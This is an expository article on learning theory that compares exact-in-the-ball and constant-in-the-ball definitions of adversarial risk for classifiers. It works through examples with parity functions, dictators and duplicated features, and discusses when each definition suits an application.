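# Exact-in-the-ball and constant-in-the-ball adversarial risk: two definitions of robustness and when to aim for each

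## The two definitions and what each asks of a classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or a digit to an image. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, and adversarial risk is the probability that a randomly drawn input can be changed in this way. In the best-known early case, from 2013, Szegedy and colleagues altered a photograph of a school bus by an amount too small for the human eye to notice, and a neural network that had labelled the original correctly labelled the altered picture an ostrich. They coined the term "adversarial example", although researchers on spam filtering had worked on the problem about a decade earlier, as Gourdeau (2023) recounts in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*.

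These are evasion attacks. The adversary changes an input at test time, after training has ended and the classifier is fixed. Poisoning attacks, in which the adversary tampers with the training data, are a separate subject.

Researchers disagree about what it means for a classifier to get a changed input wrong. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that adversarial risk has no universally agreed definition, and *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) calls the two main candidates "in some respects contradictory". The disagreement arises because a changed input has two possible right answers: the correct label of the original input and the correct label of the changed input.

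### The learning set-up

Much of the theory uses very simple inputs, strings of n bits, which together form the Boolean hypercube {0,1}^n. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ. An adversary with budget ρ may change an input x into any string within Hamming distance ρ of it. These strings, including x itself, form the perturbation ball B_ρ(x). The ball grows fast, and with n = 100 and ρ = 3 it already holds 166,751 strings.

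The target concept c is a function that gives every string its true label, 0 or 1. The learner has no direct access to c. It has a concept class, a set of functions that contains c, and a sample of inputs x drawn at random from a distribution D, each with its label c(x). It uses these to produce a hypothesis h, its best guess at c. The ordinary error of h is the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x) for a fresh x from D. The error region is the set of strings on which h and c disagree.

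In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, the learner is given two small numbers ε and δ and must produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. "Probably" allows for an unlucky sample, and "approximately" allows for a small remaining error. The sample complexity is the number of examples that suffices, and a learner is statistically efficient if this number grows only polynomially in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the target's description.

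PAC guarantees are distribution-free: they hold for any D, provided that the training and test inputs both come from it. A proper learner must choose its hypothesis from the concept class, while an improper one may output any function. The model as described also assumes that some function in the class makes no errors, which is called realizability. The agnostic version drops this assumption and requires the learner only to do nearly as well as the best function in the class.

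The number of examples needed to learn a class of classifiers depends on how rich the class is. The usual measure of richness is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3 because they can split some sets of three points in all eight ways but no set of four points in all sixteen. The sample complexity of PAC learning grows in proportion to d, up to a logarithmic factor in 1/ε for the simplest learners.

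Exact learning is more demanding because the hypothesis must equal the target on every string, including strings that D never produces. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) shows that a learner may need exponentially many random examples to achieve this, even under the uniform distribution. Theorists therefore often let an exact learner make queries. In a membership query, the learner picks any string z and receives c(z). In an equivalence query, it submits a hypothesis h and receives either confirmation that h = c or a string on which the two differ.

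The gap between PAC and exact learning matters once there is an adversary. A PAC learner can be wrong on strings that D almost never produces, because those mistakes barely raise its error, but an adversary may need only a small change to turn a common input into one of those strings.

### The formal definitions

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, set the two definitions side by side under the names exact-in-the-ball and constant-in-the-ball risk. For a hypothesis h, a target c and a budget ρ:

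R^E_ρ(h, c) = Pr over x from D [ some z in B_ρ(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z) ]

R^C_ρ(h, c) = Pr over x from D [ some z in B_ρ(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x) ]

The formulas differ only in whether c is evaluated at z or at x. At ρ = 0 the ball contains only x, so both risks reduce to the ordinary error. For R^E to be zero, h must match the target throughout the ball around almost every input. R^C is zero only if, for almost every input x, h is correct at x and gives the same output throughout the ball, hence the name "constant".

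A small example shows how the two definitions differ. A car-hire firm uses a form with two boxes, one for "holds a licence" and one for "has insurance". The correct rule c accepts a driver only if both boxes are ticked. A learner's hypothesis h checks only the licence box. Both functions accept the form x = 11, which has both boxes ticked, and the adversary can change one box.

| Form z after the change | h(z) | c(z) | c(x) | Exact-in-the-ball | Constant-in-the-ball |
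|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (no change) | 1 | 1 | 1 | passes | passes |
| 01 (licence box cleared) | 0 | 0 | 1 | passes | fails |
| 10 (insurance box cleared) | 1 | 0 | 1 | fails | passes |

When the adversary clears the licence box, h refuses the driver, as does the correct rule. This is not an error under exact-in-the-ball robustness, but it is under constant-in-the-ball robustness, because the original form deserved acceptance. When the adversary clears the insurance box, h still accepts the driver. Its output stays constant but is wrong for the altered form, so this is an error only under exact-in-the-ball robustness. The form x therefore counts against h under both definitions, but because of different changes.

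Suppose next that all four possible forms are equally likely. The hypothesis errs only on 10, so its ordinary error is 1/4. Three of the four forms lie within one change of 10, so R^E = 3/4. R^C = 1 because every form has, within one change, a string on which h differs from the original's label. In general, R^E is the probability that an input falls within distance ρ of the error region. Even rare erroneous strings can therefore add a lot to R^E if they are close to much of the data, while errors far from all the data add nothing.

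The definitions differ most at the largest budget, ρ = n, where the ball is the entire hypercube. A single mistake anywhere brings R^E to 1, so a learner can only keep it low by learning the target exactly. Under R^C, any hypothesis that ever outputs both labels has risk 1, and the best choice is the constant function that outputs the more common label. Gourdeau lists this among the main contrasts between the two definitions.

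Either risk can replace the ordinary error in the PAC model. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) uses R^E. In its definition, an algorithm ρ-robustly learns a class if, for every target in the class and every distribution in a stated family, polynomially many examples are enough to bring R^E below ε with probability above 1 − δ.

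### Three comparisons and their names

Papers often use several names for the same definition, and sometimes one name for different definitions. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions into three kinds according to what h(z) is compared with.

| z counts as a failure when | Name in the 2018 taxonomy | Other names | Needed to check one input x |
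|---|---|---|---|
| h(z) ≠ h(x) | prediction-change | none standard | h alone |
| h(z) ≠ c(x) | corrupted-instance | constant-in-the-ball, corrupted-input robustness, robust loss, often plain "adversarial risk" | h and the label of x |
| h(z) ≠ c(z) | error-region | exact-in-the-ball | h and the truth throughout the ball |

According to Diochnos and colleagues, the 2013 paper with the school bus used the prediction-change definition. Feige and colleagues worked with corrupted inputs in 2015, and Madry and colleagues later did the same in an influential framework for training robust networks. Gilmer and colleagues implicitly used the error-region definition in a study of data spread over a sphere.

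Corrupted-instance risk is the most widely used of the three, but it often appears in a different form. Papers on neural networks usually define adversarial risk as the expected worst loss the adversary can cause by moving the input while the label y stays fixed. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, show that this equals R^C for the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The worst loss over the ball is 1 exactly when some z in the ball has h(z) ≠ c(x), so its expected value is the probability that defines R^C.

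Prediction-change risk ignores the truth, so a network that gives the same wrong answer everywhere gets a perfect score, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. This flaw can be hard to see in practice, because prediction-change risk and R^C are close whenever the classifier is accurate on unchanged inputs. An input x fails under R^C if h is already wrong at x, or if h is right at x but changes somewhere in the ball. So R^C is at least the prediction-change risk and exceeds it by at most the ordinary error. For a network with 1% ordinary error, the two differ by at most one percentage point, but no similar bound relates either of them to R^E.

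### A corrupted input or a new question

The choice between c(x) and c(z) depends on what a change to the input means.

On one reading it is a corruption. Someone writes a 1 on a cheque, and a smudge on the scan makes it look like a 7. The bank still owes the amount the customer wrote, so the right answer is the label of the original, c(x), and R^C is the risk to measure. Wang and colleagues give a medical case of the same type: imaging equipment adds noise, and the noise varies from one hospital to another, but the patient's disease does not vary with the scanner. (They go on to argue that for random noise of this sort an average over perturbations is a better measure than the worst case. That is a separate choice from the one between c(x) and c(z).)

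On the other reading, the changed input z has its own correct label, c(z), and R^E is the risk to measure. Suppose a driver lets their insurance lapse and edits the form to match. The firm should now refuse, so a classifier whose output stayed at "yes" would be wrong. Gourdeau and colleagues (2019) distinguish fidelity to the target, which R^E measures, from sensitivity to corruptions of the input, which R^C measures.

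Which reading applies depends on whether the facts changed along with the record, and this can't be determined from the strings alone. If a clerk clears the insurance box by mistake, the form changes from 11 to 10, just as it does when the policy lapses, but the driver is still insured and the right answer is still to accept. Someone choosing between the definitions therefore has to know how changes arise in the application.

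Under the corruption reading, the right answer depends on the original input, which the classifier never sees. If two inputs with opposite labels can both be corrupted into the same string z, then any value of h(z) is wrong for one of them. On the hypercube this happens whenever the two inputs are within distance 2ρ of each other, because some string halfway between them is within ρ of both. R^C can therefore reach zero only if every input in the data with label 0 is more than 2ρ from every input with label 1.

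In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) reject the usual definition for this reason. They argue that it assumes the label stays the same near x, and so penalises a classifier for correctly changing its prediction when the true label changes. They show images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) in which a modest perturbation changes the true label; in some, the adversary altered only 4.5% of the pixels. The objection is sound if each altered image should be labelled afresh. It is weaker for the smudged cheque, where the correct label is what the customer wrote, and where a bank would want to know how often smudges lead to wrong payments even if no classifier could do better.

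The difficulty with the new-question reading is that c(z) has to exist for every z in the ball. A rule for hiring out cars gives an answer for every possible form, but people can't always label an image. Gourdeau cites a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang let a learning algorithm query people about handwritten characters, and many of the images it generated looked meaningless to the people labelling them. Slightly changing a real digit is less likely to produce a meaningless image than generating one from scratch, but as the budget grows, it becomes less safe to assume that every string in the ball has a true label.

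### When the two risks agree

The two risks coincide when the truth is constant in the ball around almost every input, that is, when

Pr over x from D [ some z in B_ρ(x) has c(z) ≠ c(x) ] = 0.

If c(z) = c(x) for every z in the ball, then h(z) ≠ c(z) and h(z) ≠ c(x) are the same condition for any h. Diochnos and colleagues call this property of c "truth proximity", and Suggala and colleagues state it as a margin condition on the best possible classifier. If h is also correct on the unchanged inputs, prediction-change risk agrees with the other two definitions.

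The two risks can disagree only about inputs whose ball contains a change of true label. So if the condition fails, R^E and R^C still differ, for every h, by at most the probability of drawing such an input, which is the probability on the left. If 2% of the data lie close enough to the true boundary for their ball to cross it, the choice of definition changes the score by at most two percentage points. If half the data do, the limit rises to 50 points, and the choice can largely determine the score.

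Gourdeau suggests that the condition generally holds for CIFAR-10, where a boat is far from a dog, but that it is doubtful for MNIST, where a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8 and some digits could be either a 1 or a 7. In the theory of bit strings, the condition usually fails. Suppose that every string has positive probability, as under the uniform distribution, and that the budget is at least 1. The condition then requires that flipping one bit never changes the true label. Since any string can be turned into any other by flipping one bit at a time, the target would have to be constant on the whole hypercube. For every other target, the two definitions differ for some hypothesis. Gourdeau and colleagues (2022) chose R^E because their learning problems put considerable probability near the boundary.

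A good score on one risk also doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. Suppose the car-hire firm only ever receives the form 11, and the adversary can make at most one change to it.

- A hypothesis that accepts everyone has R^C = 0, because its output never moves from the correct label of 11. Its R^E is 1, because it also accepts 01 and 10, which the correct rule refuses.
- A hypothesis that accepts when the two boxes agree has R^E = 0. It treats 11, 01 and 10 correctly, and its one mistake, on the blank form 00, is two changes away and out of reach. Its R^C is 1, because clearing either box changes its output. The correct rule itself gets the same two scores.

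For the same target, data and budget, the hypothesis with the best possible score under one definition has the worst possible score under the other, and vice versa. So in general, neither R^C nor R^E can be bounded by a multiple of the other.

### What it takes to measure each risk

To check one input x under R^C, an evaluator needs the label of x, which comes with the data, and the ability to run h. In the earlier example with 100 bits and a budget of 3, that means one true label and up to 166,751 runs of h. Checking the same input under R^E may require the true label of each of those 166,751 strings, and a random sample will contain hardly any of them. On the hypercube, membership queries can in principle supply the missing labels. For real-valued inputs the ball is infinite, and Gourdeau and colleagues (2019) observe that neither risk can then be computed by enumeration alone; the evaluator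 needs some further property of h, and for R^E of c too, such as a limit on how quickly the function can change.

Many practitioners choose between the definitions based on whether perturbed points have labels. Wang and colleagues adopt the corrupted-instance definition because the error-region one typically can't be measured without those labels. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) likewise treats an accuracy-based metric as usable only where true labels are available throughout the neighbourhood.

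Diochnos and colleagues resist this argument. They separate what a risk means from how to estimate it, and hold that the other definitions may approximate error-region risk but don't replace it. Theory gives them some support, because a proof can bound R^E for every hypothesis a learner might produce without computing it on a sample. Gourdeau's guarantees for learners that see only random examples work this way, and learners with extra access to labels can go further. But such proofs rest on assumptions about the concept class and the distribution that someone with a trained network and a folder of test images usually can't justify. For that person, R^C is the available measure, and how well it approximates R^E depends on how much of the data lies near the true boundary.

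Another practical advantage of R^C is that it does not need a target function. In many data sets, the same input can have different labels because annotators disagree or the input omits something relevant. The natural description is then a joint distribution over inputs x and labels y, as in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) and other papers. Replacing c(x) with y makes R^C the probability that some z in the ball has h(z) ≠ y. R^E has no direct counterpart, because a pair (x, y) gives no information about the correct label at z. Using R^E here requires a reference classifier, such as human vision, to define the correct labels.

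In this wider setting, Pydi and Jog derive the lowest value of R^C that any classifier can reach. For two equally likely classes with inputs in a continuous space, it is (1 − D_ρ)/2. Here D_ρ is the smallest possible fraction of pairs more than 2ρ apart when each input of one class is paired with an input of the other. If no two inputs from opposite classes lie within 2ρ of each other, D_ρ is 1 and the lowest risk is 0. D_ρ falls to 0 when all the inputs can be paired within 2ρ, and the best classifier then does no better than random guessing.

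Data are robustly realizable if some hypothesis in the class reaches R^C = 0. Papers on constant-in-the-ball learning often shorten this to "realizable", but in PAC theory that word means only that some hypothesis in the class makes no ordinary errors. The PAC property is weaker because a classifier that makes no ordinary errors can still change its output inside the ball.

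## Parity functions: a class that can be learned exactly but is never constant in a ball

A parity function outputs 1 if a bit string has an odd number of ones at certain positions, and 0 if the number is even. The relevant positions form an index set I, a subset of {1, …, n}, and the function is

f_I(x) = (sum of x_i over all i in I) mod 2.

With n = 5 and I = {1, 3, 4}, the string 10110 has three ones at the relevant positions, so its label is 1. Bits 2 and 5 have no effect. Engineers use parities to catch transmission errors. The sender appends one bit to each message so that the total number of ones is even, and a receiver who counts an odd number knows the message was damaged.

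Flipping a relevant bit changes the count by one and so reverses the label. Unless I is empty, every string therefore has a neighbour one flip away with the opposite label, and the target takes both values in every ball of radius 1 or more. Scoring the target c against itself gives, for every distribution and every budget ρ ≥ 1,

R^C_ρ(c, c) = 1 and R^E_ρ(c, c) = 0.

Flipping one relevant bit of x changes the output of c, so the adversary succeeds under R^C even when the learner has found c exactly. The adversary cannot succeed against the same hypothesis under R^E, because that would require a string z with c(z) ≠ c(z).

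### Learning a parity exactly

Write a_i = 1 if position i is relevant and a_i = 0 if it is not. Each labelled example (x, y) then gives a linear equation in the unknowns a_1, …, a_n:

a_1x_1 + … + a_nx_n = y (mod 2).

The standard algorithm, which *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* reviews, solves these equations by Gaussian elimination, adding equations together to remove one unknown at a time. Suppose n = 3 and the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0. The equations are a_1 + a_2 = 1, a_2 + a_3 = 1 and a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 0. Adding the first to the third gives a_3 = 1. The second then gives a_2 = 0, and the first gives a_1 = 1, so the target is the parity of bits 1 and 3.

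Three examples were enough because the strings are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a mod-2 sum of the others. If a string is a sum of earlier ones, the learner can already work out its label, so the example adds nothing. In general the learner needs n independent strings. Once it has k, their sums make up 2^k of the 2^n possible strings, so a new uniformly random example is useless with probability 2^(k−n). This probability is negligible at first but reaches 1/2 for the last string needed. For large n, a sample of n random strings is linearly independent with probability only about 0.289, a figure that appears in a proof in *Achieving the Capacity of a DNA Storage Channel with Linear Coding Schemes* (2021).

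A few extra examples make it very likely that the sample contains n independent ones. A lemma in *Low Rank Parity Check Codes* (2019) shows that n + k uniform examples fail to include n independent ones with probability at most 2^(−k). For n = 100, the chance that 120 examples fail to identify the target among the 2^100 candidates is therefore less than one in a million. A learner with membership queries can find the index set with certainty using n queries, because the label of the string whose only 1 is at position i is a_i.

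All this assumes correct labels. If each label is wrong with probability 1/4, the sum of s labels is wrong with probability 1/2 − (1/2)^(s+1) (*Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*). Elimination adds many equations together, and a sum of just ten labels is wrong 49.95% of the time. The best known algorithm for noisy parities runs in time 2^{O(n/log n)}, according to Bshouty and Haddad (2024) in *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning*. Several cryptographic constructions rely on the problem being hard.

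Exact learning also depends on the distribution, which need not be uniform. Gourdeau proves that parities are exactly learnable under α-log-Lipschitz distributions, in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by a factor of at most α. Two different parities f_I and f_J disagree on x when x has an odd number of ones at the positions in only one of the two index sets. Under an α-log-Lipschitz distribution, this happens with probability at least 1/(1 + α), which is 1/2 for the uniform distribution (α = 1). Every wrong parity therefore has error of at least 1/(1 + α), so a proper PAC learner with error tolerance ε below this bound has to return the target. Without such a condition, exact learning can fail, for instance when two bits always agree in the data.

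### From exact learning to zero exact-in-the-ball risk

If a learner finds the target, then h(z) = c(z) for every string z. No ball contains a string on which h and c differ, so R^E_ρ(h, c) = 0 for every distribution and every budget. A learner that finds the target with probability at least 1 − δ therefore achieves R^E = 0 with at least that probability.

The proof holds for any class that can be learned exactly, because it uses no other property of parities. Diochnos and colleagues state the same fact in terms of distance. They measure robustness as the average distance from an input to the nearest error, which is infinite when there are no errors.

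The guarantee is also stronger than an ordinary PAC guarantee, which covers only test inputs from the training distribution. A learner that has identified a parity from uniformly random strings also has R^E = 0 on inputs from any other distribution.

If a proper learner returns a wrong parity f_J, then R^E = 1 at budget 1, because wherever f_J is right, flipping one bit at a position where I and J differ makes it wrong. Gourdeau describes exact learning as necessary for robustness here, which is true for proper learners, but an improper learner can make some errors and still have low risk. Under the uniform distribution and at budget 1, a hypothesis that matches the target on all strings but one has an R^E of only (n + 1)/2^n.

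### Why a constant beats the truth under R^C

Under the uniform distribution, every hypothesis has an R^C of at least 1/2 at budget 1, so no alternative to the target, whose R^C is 1, does well.

To prove this, fix a relevant position i and pair each string x with the string x′ that differs from it only at position i. This divides the hypercube into 2^(n−1) pairs, and the two members of each pair have opposite labels. The string x lies in its own ball and also in the ball around x′. There are two cases:

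- If h(x) = c(x), then h(x) ≠ c(x′). An adversary who starts from x′ can move to x and cause a failure, so x′ counts towards R^C.
- If h(x) ≠ c(x), then x counts towards R^C without any change.

Either way, at least one string in each pair counts toward R^C. All strings are equally likely, so R^C is at least 1/2. A larger budget only gives the adversary more options, so the bound holds for every ρ ≥ 1.

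The constant function 0 reaches this bound. It is wrong on the strings with label 1, which make up exactly half of the hypercube, and for every other string it gives the correct label throughout the ball. Under the uniform distribution, with any budget of at least 1, the scores are:

| Hypothesis | Ordinary error | R^E | R^C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target f_I | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The constant 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
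| Another non-constant parity f_J | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

A learner that minimises R^C will therefore choose a constant function over the target parity, even though the constant does no better than random guessing on unaltered data. Gourdeau shows that a constant also has lower R^C than the target for monotone conjunctions.

The pairing argument is an instance of a general method. Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, draw a graph that links two inputs when they have opposite labels and the adversary can turn both into the same string. If no two links in a set share an input, any learner must make an error on each link. Given a set of inputs that touches every link in the graph, they construct a learner that errs only on inputs in that set. The largest total weight of such a set of links equals the smallest total weight of such a set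 of inputs, and this common value is the lowest achievable risk. For parities, the pairs (x, x′) together contain every string, the strings with label 1 touch every link, and the learner built from them is the constant 0. The result also holds for learners that randomise their predictions.

### What happens as the ball grows

As the budget increases, the adversary can turn more pairs of oppositely labelled inputs into the same string, and minimising R^C increasingly favours a constant hypothesis. For example, the target might be the parity of three bits, with data containing only 000, labelled 0, and 111, labelled 1, equally often. At budget 1, a majority vote over the three bits has R^C = 0, because one flip leaves two bits intact. At budget 2, the adversary can turn either input into 100, so every hypothesis fails on at least one of them, and no hypothesis does better than a constant, which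 has R^C = 1/2. At ρ = n, the adversary can turn any two inputs into the same string, so a constant is the best choice for any data.

The target minimises R^E at every budget because its risk is always 0. The budget does affect how well other hypotheses can do. With n = 10 and the uniform distribution, a hypothesis that is wrong on just one of the 1,024 strings has an R^E equal to the share of strings within distance ρ of that string, which is 0.1% at budget 0, 1.1% at budget 1, 17% at budget 3, 62% at budget 5 and 100% at budget 10. At budget 10, every hypothesis other than the target has an R^E of 1.

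Gourdeau's thesis compares the two risks on four properties, which amount to the following:

| Property | R^C | R^E |
|---|---|---|
| The target always has risk zero | No | Yes |
| No hypothesis can have a lower risk than the target | No | Yes |
| A labelled sample is enough to compute a hypothesis's risk on that sample | Yes | No |
| Best hypothesis as the budget approaches n | A constant | The target |

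Parities are a counterexample for the first two entries under R^C. Gourdeau and colleagues treat these entries as drawbacks of R^C. They favour R^E because they want the adversary's power to come from making the hypothesis and the target differ.

### The reply from those who prefer R^C

Someone who prefers R^C can accept all of these calculations and still reject the conclusion, because they have in mind tasks like the smudged cheque, where the label of the original is the right answer. Feige and colleagues give the example of a program that decides which employees deserve a bonus, when a manager can first round the reported working hours up or down. *Robust Online Learning* (February 2026) still sets the task this way, with the learner predicting from the altered input and only afterwards seeing the original and its label. If the label depends on a single bit and the adversary can flip that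 bit, the altered input isn't enough to determine the original label. No classifier can then be robust to corrupted bits, and a high R^C correctly reflects this.

On this view there is no reason to expect the target to have zero risk, because the best rule for clean inputs may not be the best rule for corrupted ones. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, warns against confusing the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can reach with the adversarial risk of the classifier that is best on clean data. For parities under the uniform distribution, these are 1/2 and 1 respectively. In the three-bit example, the majority vote disagrees with the target on 100, where the parity is 1, but it is the sensible way to read a bit that someone sent three times over a noisy line.

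The lowest achievable R^C is also useful in practice, because it shows whether a given budget leaves any room for robust classification. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calculates this bound for image data sets and compares it with the performance of robustly trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The gap grew with the budget and was especially large for CIFAR-10, so the data alone do not explain how often those networks failed. For parities, a constant classifier already reaches the bound, so there is no such gap.

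The reply is convincing when the original label is what matters. A designer who finds that the lowest possible R^C is 1/2 knows that a better classifier won't help, and can protect the bits or send each one several times. The reply is less convincing as advice on what to train for, because a learner that minimises R^C on this task returns a constant classifier without indicating that the task was hopeless.

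It does not apply when the goal is to find the parity of the altered string, as in the transmission check. Every message leaves the sender with an even number of ones, so its original label is 0. A receiver that always outputs 0 has R^C = 0, although it never detects a damaged message. The true parity function detects every single-bit error but has R^C = 1.

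## A copied feature: learning without error and still failing exact-in-the-ball

A dictator is a function that returns one fixed bit of its input. The name comes from voting theory, where a dictator is a voter whose ballot alone decides the result. There are n dictators on strings of n bits, and few classes are easier to PAC-learn. With n = 100, a learner that returns any dictator consistent with 1,000 random examples has an error of at most 1% with probability above 99%, whatever the distribution.

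Every dictator is a parity with one relevant bit, so a learner with uniformly random examples can find it exactly and reach R^E = 0. This guarantee fails when one bit of the data is a copy of another.

### Two dictators that no sample can separate

Gourdeau and colleagues consider a distribution in which x_1 = x_2 in every input and each later bit is a fair coin flip. The target is either c_1(x) = x_1 or c_2(x) = x_2. These functions agree on every input that can occur, so both have zero ordinary error whichever is the target. Every other dictator (a function that returns a single input bit) is wrong half the time. A proper PAC learner with error tolerance 1/3 therefore returns c_1 or c_2 and has zero ordinary error.

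Now let the adversary flip one bit. Take any input x and flip its first bit to get z. The first two bits of z differ, so c_1(z) ≠ c_2(z), and whatever value h(z) takes is wrong for one of the two targets. Every input therefore counts against h under at least one target:

R^E_1(h, c_1) + R^E_1(h, c_2) ≥ 1.

Suppose a fair coin decides which dictator is the target. The labelled sample looks the same either way, so the learner's choice of h cannot depend on the coin, and its expected R^E, averaged over the coin flip, is at least 1/2. The learner's expected R^E is therefore at least 1/2 for at least one of the two dictators. This bound holds for any sample size, so more data would not help.

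A learner that hedges by outputting 1 only when both bits are 1 does worse than one that picks one dictator at random. The hedging rule outputs 0 on strings that begin 10, which is wrong if the target is c_1, and on strings that begin 01, which is wrong if the target is c_2. Every input is one flip away from a string of each kind, so the rule has R^E = 1 against both targets.

### The triangle inequality

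The argument rests on a general property of exact-in-the-ball risk. For any two targets c_1 and c_2, any hypothesis h, any distribution and any budget,

R^E_ρ(c_1, c_2) ≤ R^E_ρ(h, c_1) + R^E_ρ(h, c_2).

To prove it, take an input x that counts towards the left-hand side. Its ball contains some z with c_1(z) ≠ c_2(z). Since h(z) is either 0 or 1, it differs from c_1(z) or from c_2(z), so x also counts towards one of the terms on the right. Adding up the probabilities of all such x gives the inequality. So if two possible targets are far apart in R^E and the sample does not separate them, every hypothesis is far from at least one of them.

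R^C has no such property. Suppose the data contain only the string 00, the budget is 1, c_1 is the first bit, and c_2 and h are both the constant 0. Both targets label 00 as 0 and h always outputs 0, so R^C(h, c_1) = R^C(h, c_2) = 0. Yet R^C(c_1, c_2) = 1, because changing 00 to 10 changes the output of c_1. Under R^C, one hypothesis can therefore have zero risk against two targets that disagree one bit away from the data. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proves that a number of examples linear in the VC dimension is enough for distribution-free learning under R^C when the data are robustly realizable.

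### Only trivial classes are learnable for every distribution

Gourdeau and colleagues prove that, under R^E and with a budget of at least 1, a class is efficiently learnable for every distribution only if it is trivial. They call a class trivial if, for each n, it has at most two functions and, when it has two, they disagree on every string. The two constant functions form such a class, as do a dictator and its negation. In a trivial class, a single labelled example identifies the target. Even a class that contains only c_1 and c_2 from the example above is non-trivial.

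The proof starts with two functions in a non-trivial class, c_1 and c_2, that agree on some string and disagree on another. (Any class of three or more functions contains such a pair, because each function has only one exact opposite.) If we change the first string into the second one bit at a time, the functions must go from agreeing to disagreeing at some step. Let z be the string just before that step, so that c_1(z) = c_2(z), but flipping one particular bit of z gives a string on which they differ.

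Let I be the set of positions that affect c_1 or c_2. Under the distribution, all bits are independent. A bit at a position i in I equals z_i with probability 1 − η, and every other bit is a fair coin. Every string on the hypercube can occur because η is positive, but almost every input matches z on I because η shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. For the two dictators, z could begin with 00. The first two bits would then both be 0 nearly always, though they would no longer be copies of each other.

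The functions c_1 and c_2 agree on every input that matches z on I. All m examples in a sample match with probability (1 − η)^(m|I|), where |I| is the number of positions in I. With n = 100, η = one in a billion and a million examples, this probability is at least 0.90 even if all 100 positions matter. The learner then has no evidence about which function is the target. Meanwhile an adversary can flip one bit of any matching input to reach a string where c_1 and c_2 disagree, so

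R^E_1(c_1, c_2) ≥ (1 − η)^|I|,

which is about 0.9999999 with the same numbers.

A fair coin again chooses the target. In at least 90% of samples, the learner's hypothesis does not depend on the coin, and by the triangle inequality its risks against the two targets sum to at least 0.9999999. The learner's expected risk is therefore at least 0.45, so it is at least 0.45 for one of the two targets.

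The same problem arises with any fixed number of examples, not just a million. A distribution-free guarantee must fix a polynomial sample size before the distribution is chosen, and whoever chooses the distribution can then make η so small that this many examples are not enough. Since every string has positive probability, a much larger sample would eventually include informative strings, so this version of the theorem is about sample efficiency. If η = 0, informative strings never appear, and even unlimited data are not enough, as Gourdeau notes. Unlimited computing power would not help in either case.

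One way to avoid this failure is to restrict the distribution. Flipping a bit in I changes a string's probability by a factor of (1 − η)/η, which is about a billion in the example. A log-Lipschitz condition with a fixed, moderate α rules out such large changes.

### Three copies

An extension of the dictator example shows how much the two definitions can differ on the same data. Suppose the target is the first bit, x_1, and that x_1 = x_2 = x_3 in every input. The shared value is 0 or 1 equally often, and the adversary can flip one bit.

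| Hypothesis | Ordinary error | R^E | R^C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 (the target) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x_2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of the three bits | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Constant 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

As in the three-bit parity example, the majority vote withstands one flip, so its R^C is 0. Its R^E is 1 because the adversary can flip the first bit, which changes the true label but not the vote. R^E is also 1 if the target is x_2 or x_3, since the adversary can flip that bit instead. This contrast needs three copies because with only two, the adversary can turn both 00 and 11 into 10, and no hypothesis has an R^C below 1/2.

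R^C is the relevant score if the copies are repeated transmissions of one answer. If only the first bit determines the label, and the other two have just matched it so far, the majority vote is wrong on the input 100.

Copies cause no trouble under either definition when the true label is determined by majority votes among the copies. Gourdeau and colleagues use this to show that robust learning can be computationally hard. They take a problem that is hard to learn, repeat each input bit 2k + 1 times, define the true label by the majority in each block, and append that label as one extra bit. An ordinary learner can read off the last bit, but a learner that must withstand k flips cannot rely on it and has to solve the original problem. Since k flips never change the majority in a block, the true label stays the same throughout the ball, and the result holds for both R^E and R^C.

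### Whether a broken copy has a true label

One objection to the dictator example is that strings with x_1 ≠ x_2 never occur, so they have no correct label. Gourdeau raises this objection in her own thesis. If a feature is duplicated, she writes, an input whose copies differ is not a meaningful instance of the problem, and it may be unfair to require a learner to do well on it. The 2019 paper similarly ends by suggesting that correctness throughout a ball may be "asking for too much".

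The objection is right when the features agree by definition. Suppose a medical record gives a patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a typing error changes one of the figures. The altered record describes no possible patient. The prediction should match the original record's label, so R^C is the appropriate risk here.

It is much weaker when the features agree only by coincidence. Suppose the car-hire firm's form has one box for "holds a valid licence" and another for "has passed the driving test", and the boxes match on every past form. Then a court suspends a driver's licence. The driver's new form has only the test box ticked, and the firm should refuse, but no learner could have worked that out from the old forms. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a real case of the same kind, in which a system trained on lung scans from before 2019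 may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19 because its training data contained none.

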